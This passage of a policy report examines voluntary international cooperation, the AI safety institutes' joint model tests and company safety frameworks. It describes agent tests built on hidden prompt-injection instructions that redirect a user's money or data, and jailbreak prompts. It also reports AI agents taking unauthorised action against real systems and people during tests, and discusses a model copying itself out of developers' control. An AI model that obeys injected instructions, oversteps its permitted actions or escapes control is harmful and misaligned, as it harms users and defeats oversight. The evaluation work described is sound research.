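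Gray thought that the quality and independence of the staff explained much of the difference. She could not measure quality directly, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for living in the city where the secretariat is based, which was zero in Brussels and 50 per cent in Freetown. Organisations in more comfortable cities were more likely to be alive, as were those whose secretariats could act on their own. Gray controlled for members' wealth and conflicts, but she could not control for every other difference between cities such as Brussels and Freetown. All 70 organisations had a secretariat at some point, so having one does not guarantee activity.

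### What becomes of informal bodies

The organisations in these datasets had already become formal. To find out how often loose groups become formal, Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, compiled a list of 149 groups that began without a treaty or secretariat. Each had at least three member states, which sent senior representatives to repeated meetings. Examples include the G20 and the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common policy on missile exports.

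| Fate by 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a secretariat only | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty only | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
| Died without a replacement | 19 | 13% |

About a quarter of the 149 groups became more formal, but only 15, or 10 per cent, acquired a treaty. The true number may be lower. Vabulas and Snidal list the Arctic Council and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the Helsinki process, among the groups that gained both a treaty and a secretariat. Both have secretariats, but the Arctic Council rests on a declaration and the European organisation has never had a founding treaty.

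Full formalisation took over 20 years on average, but this figure is distorted by the inter-American system, which took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. If the average over the 11 cases were exactly 20 years, the other ten would have averaged just under 10 years. But the average includes only groups that have finished the process. Some of the 94 that are still informal may formalise later, which would raise the share that formalised and the average time.

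Vabulas and Snidal found that only 13 per cent of informal groups had died, which surprised them because these groups have no staff with jobs to defend. They compared this with an older figure of 34 per cent for formal organisations, but warned that the informal groups were younger. They also treated an informal group and its replacement as a single surviving group, whereas the data on formal organisations count a replacement as a death. Without replacements and mergers, the death rate for formal organisations falls from 39 to 21 per cent. The remaining gap could easily come from the difference in age, or from missing informal groups that met a few times and left no trace. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that they were more likely to find established groups.

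Their list also leaves out networks of lower-level officials who mostly deal with technical questions. The AI institutes' Network is probably one of these, so 10 per cent is at best a rough guide to its chances of getting a treaty.

Other definitions give different totals. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* counts any organisation founded on a non-binding text as informal, whether or not it has a secretariat. On that definition, there have been 260 informal organisations since 1925, and such organisations make up a third of the international organisations now operating. The 21 groups that gained only a secretariat would still count as informal.

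It is harder to tell why most groups stay informal. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), Vabulas and Snidal argued that states use them as substitutes for formal organisations when they need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Their later data fit this fairly well. About 32 per cent of the informal groups deal with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organisations. This fits poorly with the theory that states choose binding agreements when the stakes are high. Governments seem to value secrecy and control at least as much on security as on other issues.

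Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power, and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, put more weight on domestic politics. A government may want a formal organisation but be unable to get it approved at home. Officials with a lot of independence may prefer an informal one because it leaves them in charge. When states disagree, the more powerful ones tend to get the form they want. Vabulas and Snidal's table therefore would not show whether a group that has stayed informal for 20 years suits its members or whether some of them wanted a treaty and failed to get one.

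### The selection problem

Governments do not choose at random between binding and voluntary commitments, so a simple comparison of how well they keep each kind can be badly misleading.

Binding promises can improve compliance and still be kept less often than voluntary ones if states use them mostly for hard problems. Suppose states face 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. They keep 90 per cent of their voluntary promises on easy problems and 50 per cent on hard ones, and making a promise binding raises each rate by 10 percentage points. If they make voluntary promises on 80 easy and 20 hard problems and binding promises on the rest, they will keep 82 per cent of the voluntary promises and 68 per cent of the binding ones.

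The bias can also go the other way, if governments accept legal duties only when they already intend to do what the law requires. Political scientists debated this using the case of Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, which forbids members to restrict payments for things like imports. Members could choose when to accept this duty. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments differed from the others in ways Simmons had not measured. When von Stein adjusted for this, the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before accepting the duty and again found an effect.

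All of them studied the same treaty, so their disagreement came largely from how they dealt with selection. Data on voluntary bodies have the same problem, and often include less information for correcting it. For example, nobody knows whether the 15 groups that acquired treaties did so partly because of informal cooperation.

### Do blacklists change national law?

FATF's grey and black lists offer a better test than most, because researchers can compare listed countries with unlisted ones. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. She attributed the increase to pressure from international banks.

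Listed countries tend to have the most laws left to pass, so a researcher needs to compare them with unlisted countries whose laws were equally weak.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) doubted Morse's explanation of why the laws changed. In a fuller version of their study, they looked for financial damage and found no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, investment in shares and bonds, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. This conflicts with the fall in flows that Lagarda and Verastegui measured around the dates of listing.

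Case-Ruchala and Nance also examined how banks decide where to do business. A list of whole countries adds little to the information available to banks, because they have to check many official lists, some of which conflict, and can buy detailed information about individual clients from specialist companies.

Both findings about the lists could be true, because a government may act on the fear of losing investment even if it would have lost little or none. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth". If they are right, a voluntary body can get laws passed with a threat that would do very little harm if carried out, at least until governments realise this.

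New laws do not necessarily change what banks do. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states fully or largely follow FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen their customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries are among the worst.

### Asking for an untraceable company

The best-known of these field experiments concerned shell companies rather than bank accounts. Criminals can hide money behind a shell company, which has no real business and whose owner nobody can identify. FATF's standards are meant to prevent this, and in practice they depend on whether the firms that set up companies ask clients for proof of identity.

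Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman described what those firms do in practice in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity documents.

Firms in tax havens were much more likely to follow the standard than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and firms in poorer countries were also more likely to follow it. So some of the governments that had done the most to promote the standard were among the worst at getting their own firms to apply it.

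The researchers also randomly varied the wording of the emails. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. Fewer firms asked for identification when the supposed client offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

The researchers could randomize only the wording, not a firm's location, so the experiment does not explain why the havens did better. One likely reason is that the havens had come under heavy foreign pressure to license and inspect these firms, while most US states barely regulated them. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, and some firms might have asked for documents later.

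### Promises in the laboratory and in surveys

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a different kind of voluntary commitment in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). This kind of commitment resembles the Paris climate agreement, under which countries choose their own targets and must report on them but face no penalty for missing them.

In a laboratory experiment, groups of volunteers played for real money. Each group could avoid a shared loss if its members contributed enough, but each member had a reason to let the others pay. Members discussed a target, announced how much they planned to contribute and then decided how much to give. In some groups, they also reviewed one another's efforts.

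Review led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges, but it had little effect on what they contributed. The pledges alone would have made it look effective. This is close to what the testing game predicts for detection without consequences, and it supports Downs and colleagues against Chayes and Chayes. The result may not carry over to governments, because the players were strangers who would soon go home, while a minister who breaks a promise may have to explain it to voters and to the same foreign colleagues for years.

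In *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008), Michael Tomz asked voters about a foreign policy and told a random subset that it would break international law. Those voters were more likely to oppose the policy. Because the subset was random, the difference could not come from the kinds of country that sign treaties.

Tomz compared a policy that broke the law with the same policy when no law prohibited it. He did not test whether people would have objected as much to a broken voluntary promise, the question that matters most for bodies like the AI institutes. Dustin Tingley and Tomz came closer to testing this in 2022 with survey experiments in the United States about the Paris agreement, whose emissions targets are not legally binding. When respondents read that other countries had criticised the United States for falling short, more of them wanted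 it to comply. Criticism from abroad can therefore create some political pressure to keep a voluntary promise, although a survey cannot show whether a government would give in to that pressure.

Joshua Kertzer concluded in 2022 that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the public and elites such as politicians. He had pooled 162 comparisons in which both groups received the same experimental treatment. This makes such surveys of the public more useful as evidence about individual ministers, but a government's decision also depends on other ministries, a legislature and the companies that will bear the cost.

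The datasets cover real governments, sometimes for decades, but the researchers who compiled them could not change a commitment's legal status while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do that quite easily by giving two groups of officials the same promise and telling only one group that it was legally binding. To find out whether any difference lasted, researchers would also have to track what the officials' governments did afterwards.

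## Observation: what the network of AI safety institutes has done since 2024

The Network of AI safety institutes is too new to appear in the datasets on international organisations, but its members have published enough to show what they do together. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The institutes launched the Network six months later, when three of them had just finished the first joint test. The Network's *Mission Statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) mentioned such tests as a possible part of its work.

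### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. Two of the three public benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether their results would match.

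At first, the institutes' results didn't match. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples, but the American institute got a score of 96.4 per cent and the Singaporean institute 89.9 per cent.

The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. For example, a scoring program set to match "1200" might reject "1,200 dollars", and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the fixes, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2 per cent, with about 83 more of the test's 1,319 questions marked right.

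Debugging could not remove the differences in scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the passage does not always contain the answer. The institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The score combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer the model gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (%) |
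|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

None of these scores is a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do with careful prompting. But if a law set a pass mark of 80, the same model would pass in the United States and fail in Britain and Singapore.

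### Ten languages

The US institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples it was given were in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which focused on language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) introduced it in Paris that February in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full study, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages ranging from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Every member of the Network took part except the United States.

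The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts. Many were requests for help with crimes, piracy or invasions of privacy, and others were jailbreaks. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1 per cent of the prompts and the other to 73.7 per cent. Most languages scored slightly below English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

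The institutes also used a third model to judge every answer, because automatic scoring would make such tests much cheaper. Its verdicts differed from the human judges' on 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common difference was that it accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model's answer explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judging model accepted this answer, but the human judge thought it encouraged the user.

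Some of the human judges changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had only a few judges. Part of the 18.9 per cent may therefore reflect human inconsistency rather than machine error.

Some prompts also tested different things in different countries, even when the wording was the same. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

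### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. The Network published its results on agents when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The same nine members took part. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has two parts.

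Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data elsewhere. The rest were innocent tasks that a careless agent might mishandle, for example by posting a password in a tweet.

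The better model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other passed 23 per cent, far below the rates for conversation in the language exercise. These figures reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could fail some of the innocent tasks just because it could not use a tool properly, and about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English ended in an execution failure. A more competent agent could therefore score higher without being any more careful.

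Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The models were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, some of the machine judges passed it because it had not finished the task, but people failed it for starting.

Britain led the part on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute gave two open models 119 puzzles in which an agent must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. They then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results.

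Most of the changes the institutes tested had little effect. The agents did about as well when the institutes reworded the instructions or took away a tool. More randomness in the output hurt one model but not the other. One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, which suggested that it needed more. But it hardly did any better when the institutes doubled the budget.

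That result may apply only to fairly weak agents. The Network's later guidance cites separate British work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks.

The hacking tests also showed that two institutes can get different results even when they use the same method. Each model tried every puzzle ten times. Of the 79 easier puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. If two institutes had run each puzzle only once, one could have reported a success where the other reported a failure. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

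The members improved their methods from one exercise to the next. For the agent tests on fraud and leaks, they used two machine judges instead of one and hid the machines' verdicts from the human judges to avoid influencing them. However, the United States, which had helped lead the Llama test, did not take part in either of the later exercises. Its contribution to the agent tests was published code for running the harder hacking puzzles.

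### Eight points of agreement

The US centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The talks there concerned what good testing looks like in general. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
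- They should publish their methods so that others can repeat the test.
- They should choose whether to measure a model at its best or in normal use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each test separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
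- They should estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these, which limits what we can learn from the agreement. It does not specify how often to repeat a test, or how far a machine judge may differ from people before its scores become useless.

The members left five harder questions open. They had not settled whether each test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to do first when resources are limited, or how flexible a standard report should be. They also did not know how best to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it, or how much to publish, since details that let others check a result may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

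By July 2026, three members had published their own answers, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about things like biological weapons data and jailbreak methods. France's advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision the test will inform and to run a light test first. The other members have not committed to these papers.

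### The first guidance document

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers existing tests that a computer can score.

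Under the guidance, an evaluator first writes down why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure, then looks for a benchmark that fits. It should read some of the questions and check whether the best models already score near the top, and whether the questions might have been in a model's training data.

Next, the evaluator divides the questions into three separate groups. With 500 questions, it might use 5 for a first look, 375 for improving the prompts and settings, and 120 for the final score. If it used the same questions for improving the prompt and for the final score, it could end up with a prompt that happened to suit those questions, and the score would be too high. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. They treat the proportions as a rule of thumb, because having enough questions in each group matters more.

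The evaluator should start with a small trial, then run each question several times and keep full logs. It should record the model version, the company that hosted the model, how much reasoning the model could do and whether its safeguards were on. If another model scores the answers, people should check a sample of the scores. The evaluator should also look for cheating, such as searching the web for the answers, and for signs that the model detected it was being tested.

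Much of this would have helped in the joint tests, although none of the three reports appears among the 27 works in the bibliography. The guidance would not have removed the gap on the reading test, because it requires the same scoring for every model but lets evaluators vary the prompts to see what a model can do at its best. The British and American institutes could both follow it and still report 73.3 and 82.7, but a reader would be able to see why the scores differed.

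The guidance also gives no advice on testing in several languages, although this was the subject of one joint exercise and a large part of another. It excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful.

It also excludes the interpretation of results, even though in 2024 the members had named shared approaches to interpreting tests as one of their aims. Two governments can agree that a model solved 30 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles and still disagree about whether that makes it dangerous. Agreeing on how to interpret such results would bring them much closer to a common rule.

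### The debt to American guidance

The document draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the US centre's draft guide to automated testing. It refers to the draft ten times before the bibliography, mostly to point readers to more detail. It also takes its three principles for designing a test from the draft: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

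The Network's document cites NIST's first public draft, which NIST wrote for voluntary use and opened for comments until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. If NIST changes the draft, the Network will have to update its own document or send readers to an old version. The EU had a similar problem with the JAA's aviation standards, but in that case the outdated version was law.

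American officials saw the connection as an achievement. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), they wrote that the consensus reflected many of the US centre's efforts, including the draft. They also wanted the centre's work in the Network to spread practices that "reflect American values". NIST had a reason to exaggerate American influence, since it was explaining to an American audience why the centre took part, but the guidance supports much of what it claimed.

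This fits Krasner's account of how strong states get their standards adopted, although the other members also contributed. The guidance recommends British and Singaporean testing software and relies on British advice about getting the best performance out of a model. The American draft required few concessions from the other members, since it mainly describes careful scientific practice.

### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

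At the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, the members discussed a new name but did not agree on one. Some members had opposed it, according to the head of the South Korean institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. By December the opponents had relented, and the members adopted the present name in San Diego. Britain, which was already due to take over the leadership from the United States, became coordinator.

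The Network's removal of "safety" from its name can look like a retreat. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presents it as one of several such changes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports another, in which NIST removed the words "Safety Institute" from the name of a group that had begun with more than 280 organisations. The Network's stated purpose also changed. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to minimise harm. The 2026 guidance begins with trust and "confident adoption", and leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on misuse.

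The more favourable explanation is that the members chose a narrower task they could agree on. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable measurement. The UK government also presented the change as a renewed focus on the science, to keep up with the pace of AI development. Governments that disagree about regulation may still want reliable test results. The joint tests had also been mainly about methods from the start, when the network still had "safety" in its name.

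The favourable explanation fits the joint tests well, because the Network had never had a programme for judging whether models were safe, so the name change did not end one. It fits the guidance less well, because the members had tested jailbreaks, fraud and hacking together under the old name, but their first guidance under the new one covers none of these in depth. They plan to cover agents next. If that guidance deals with how agents might cause harm, it will be harder to argue that the Network has retreated.

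### Some convergence, almost no centralisation

The members' methods have become more alike. They have shared code, agreed on a vocabulary and run the same tests side by side, and they now have a common text. Some members also cooperate outside the full group. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks. The Network is clearly producing work and, in that sense, is not stalling.

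There is much less evidence that anyone applies the guidance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), published on 24 July, summarises the guidance and directs readers to it. This shows support, but not that Australia's own testers have changed how they work. The guidance is for outside evaluators, and members do not have to adopt it or report on its use. One way to test whether it works would be for several institutes to repeat the 2024 exercise, each following the guidance separately on the same model, and see whether their scores are closer than before.

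The members have transferred hardly any authority to the Network. Its founding statement provides for no budget, secretariat or shared staff, and the members carried out the joint tests with their own people. Singapore's institute did much of the work, running the language tests and preparing instructions for the others. Britain, as coordinator, organises meetings and drafting but cannot decide for the members. The membership was the same in July 2026 as at the launch.

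The Network has no staff of its own, which makes it cheap to run but dependent on a few governments. The struggling US centre wrote the text that the guidance relies on most. The other members could carry on without the centre, as they did in two of the joint tests. They would find it harder to replace either the British or the Singaporean institute, because those two have done most of the organising.

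China remains outside the Network. The joint tests covered Cantonese and Mandarin, but Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers and Australia's ran extra tests in Mandarin. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants the institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN members set up. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argued that this could lead to a more global understanding of what to measure and how. Working with the panel might also give Chinese researchers some contact with the Network's methods without requiring the ten members to admit China. But according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), China aims to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If it succeeds, the Network's methods could become standard among its members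 while Chinese developers follow different ones.

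## Document comparisons: whether voluntary AI standards are spreading, kept and written into law

The Network's guidance is one of many voluntary texts on AI, and nobody has yet reported how often evaluators follow it. Researchers have studied other texts more closely, some by comparing what governments wrote and others by checking what companies promised against what they published or did.

### What 20 jurisdictions have written

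*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys places such as Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU for rules on general-purpose AI. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most advanced models. The governments it covers must deal with models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax.

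The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. A text generally counted if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. From the 101 texts that counted, they extracted every section on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. A language model proposed many of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

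They coded each text's legal status separately from the force of its wording, so a guideline that uses "must" counts as non-binding but firmly worded. The 382 provisions divide as follows.

| Wording | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from a body without enforcement powers | 126 | 33% |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Requirement ("must") | 94 | 25% |
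| Prohibition ("shall not") | 64 | 17% |
| Standing task of a public body | 27 | 7% |
| Reporting duty or permission | 16 | 4% |

Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Most of the 94 "must" requirements were outside binding law.

This last finding is easy to overstate, because some of the requirements are in government guidance or in bills that have not passed. Japan's procurement guideline, for example, is written in the language of law and requires testing before a system's release, but only from companies that sell to the government. Other requirements are in bills that parliaments in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have not passed, and these are little evidence of whether people follow voluntary standards. On risk assessment, Schwab and colleagues found that all the mandatory wording outside the EU and Korea came from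 bills.

Testing is the subject closest to the work of the AI safety institutes, and 136 provisions cover it. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in Korea's framework law, require a developer to test its own model. (The study's abstract lists only the EU requirement, but its detailed findings include Korea's.) In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation may or must assess itself. Most name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a pass.

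Companies can also face more pressure to follow a voluntary text than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. A regulator can therefore give a voluntary text some force without a new law, but only over the companies it already supervises, which are mostly banks and other users of AI and seldom the developers.

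Because the mapping describes a single date, it cannot show standards spreading over time. The best evidence of borrowing is that 36 of the 101 texts name another text in the collection, and eight of them refer to the AI Act or the law amending it. This count misses governments that copied without saying so. Several governments took up the EU's category of high-risk uses, but none adopted its separate class of general-purpose models by name.

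### More standards than anyone can follow

The number of voluntary AI standards is growing. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite earlier inventories of more than 600 voluntary AI programmes and more than 1,400 AI-related technical standards. They argue that many of these overlap or compete, which leaves companies unsure which to follow and makes them pay for several audits. Each organisation that issues a standard also has a reason to keep it in use. But the inventories don't measure how similar the texts are, so they don't show how many conflict, which would be a much bigger problem than repetition.

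Faveri and colleagues suggest that AI rules could match where systems or compliance checks have to cross borders, and differ elsewhere. They compare this to shipping containers, which fit ships, trains and lorries all over the world even though countries have different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from fewer conflicting rules, although Faveri and colleagues argue that the conflicts hurt small companies most.

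A few texts have become more prominent than others, including the OECD's AI principles and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. But by late 2025, the European bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act were cooperating less with their international counterparts, which Faveri and colleagues blamed on geopolitics. If this continues, Europe could end up with binding standards that differ from the international ones.

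### What companies promised in Seoul

The best-documented promises by AI companies are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The law firm Freshfields notes that the details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

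Each company chose its own thresholds, so a company with lenient ones could easily keep its promise. It was simpler to check whether a company had published a framework at all. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. Six of them, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

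Twelve out of 20 is a mediocre rate for a promise that mainly required writing a document. But the 12 include most of the leading Western developers, so the commitments reached more of frontier AI development than one would expect from the rate.

Most of the frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as if-then commitments, in which a company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Microsoft, for example, allows models it rates as low or medium risk to be released under its ordinary rules, but requires further review and mitigation for models it rates as high or critical risk.

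These documents were poor by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 on 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could have done much better with methods that a competitor had already adopted.

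The scores measure what companies wrote, and a careful company may have written a document with little detail. There is less evidence about what companies do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked an earlier set of promises, from 2023, against public information. Six large companies scored at least 60 per cent overall, but 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some of the 11 may have protected their weights without saying so, since explaining a security system can help a thief. The study could not determine whether they had, and it attributed this to the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a way to monitor them or inform the public.

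### The pledge to pause

Anthropic, which scored highest in the comparison of frameworks, later dropped the most demanding part of its own, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

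Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on, because the least careful would then set the pace. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Before the revision, the policy already contained a weaker form of this exception. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. The revision applied the same reasoning to the pause.

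This is how a player in the testing game behaves when it expects the other side to rush. Anthropic could fairly say that an honest conditional policy is better than a pledge it would probably break. It could still choose to pause. But the Seoul commitment contains no exception for companies whose competitors carry on, and no signatory or government had the power to hold Anthropic to it. The case supports Downs and colleagues' expectation that voluntary commitments weaken when they become burdensome.

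Mengesha mainly criticizes company policies for concentrating on preventing harm while giving little guidance on what companies should do together if prevention fails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set triggers for their own safeguards, usually for one type of danger at a time. Mengesha describes a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The companies have no shared plan for this, so they would have to work one out during the crisis, without knowing how the others were likely to react.

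In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, because one company would pay for the preparation and everyone would benefit. A company also loses flexibility if it announces in advance what it will do. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and governments file their plans for specified emergencies, so that somebody can find the conflicts and gaps beforehand. Companies would start by disclosing their plans and would not have to agree on how likely each emergency is.

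### Reports to the G7

The Group of 7 has relied on disclosure too. In 2023 its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they apply the code. An OECD analysis in September 2025 covered reports from 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several Japanese companies.

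Government support is much wider than company participation. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study belong to the group of countries that back the process. Joining that group requires very little of a government, while a company has to publish a description of its practices that journalists and competitors can read.

A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare and may encourage them to copy each other. But the companies describe their own conduct, and the framework sets no pass mark. It resembles the Basel Committee's peer reviews, except that no peers review the answers.

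### How a code of practice helps with the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce what it calls systemic risks and report serious incidents. It leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory writes a safety framework, much as it promised to do in Seoul, and follows the code's more specific instructions on testing and reporting. It can then cite the code when the AI Office asks how it complies. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

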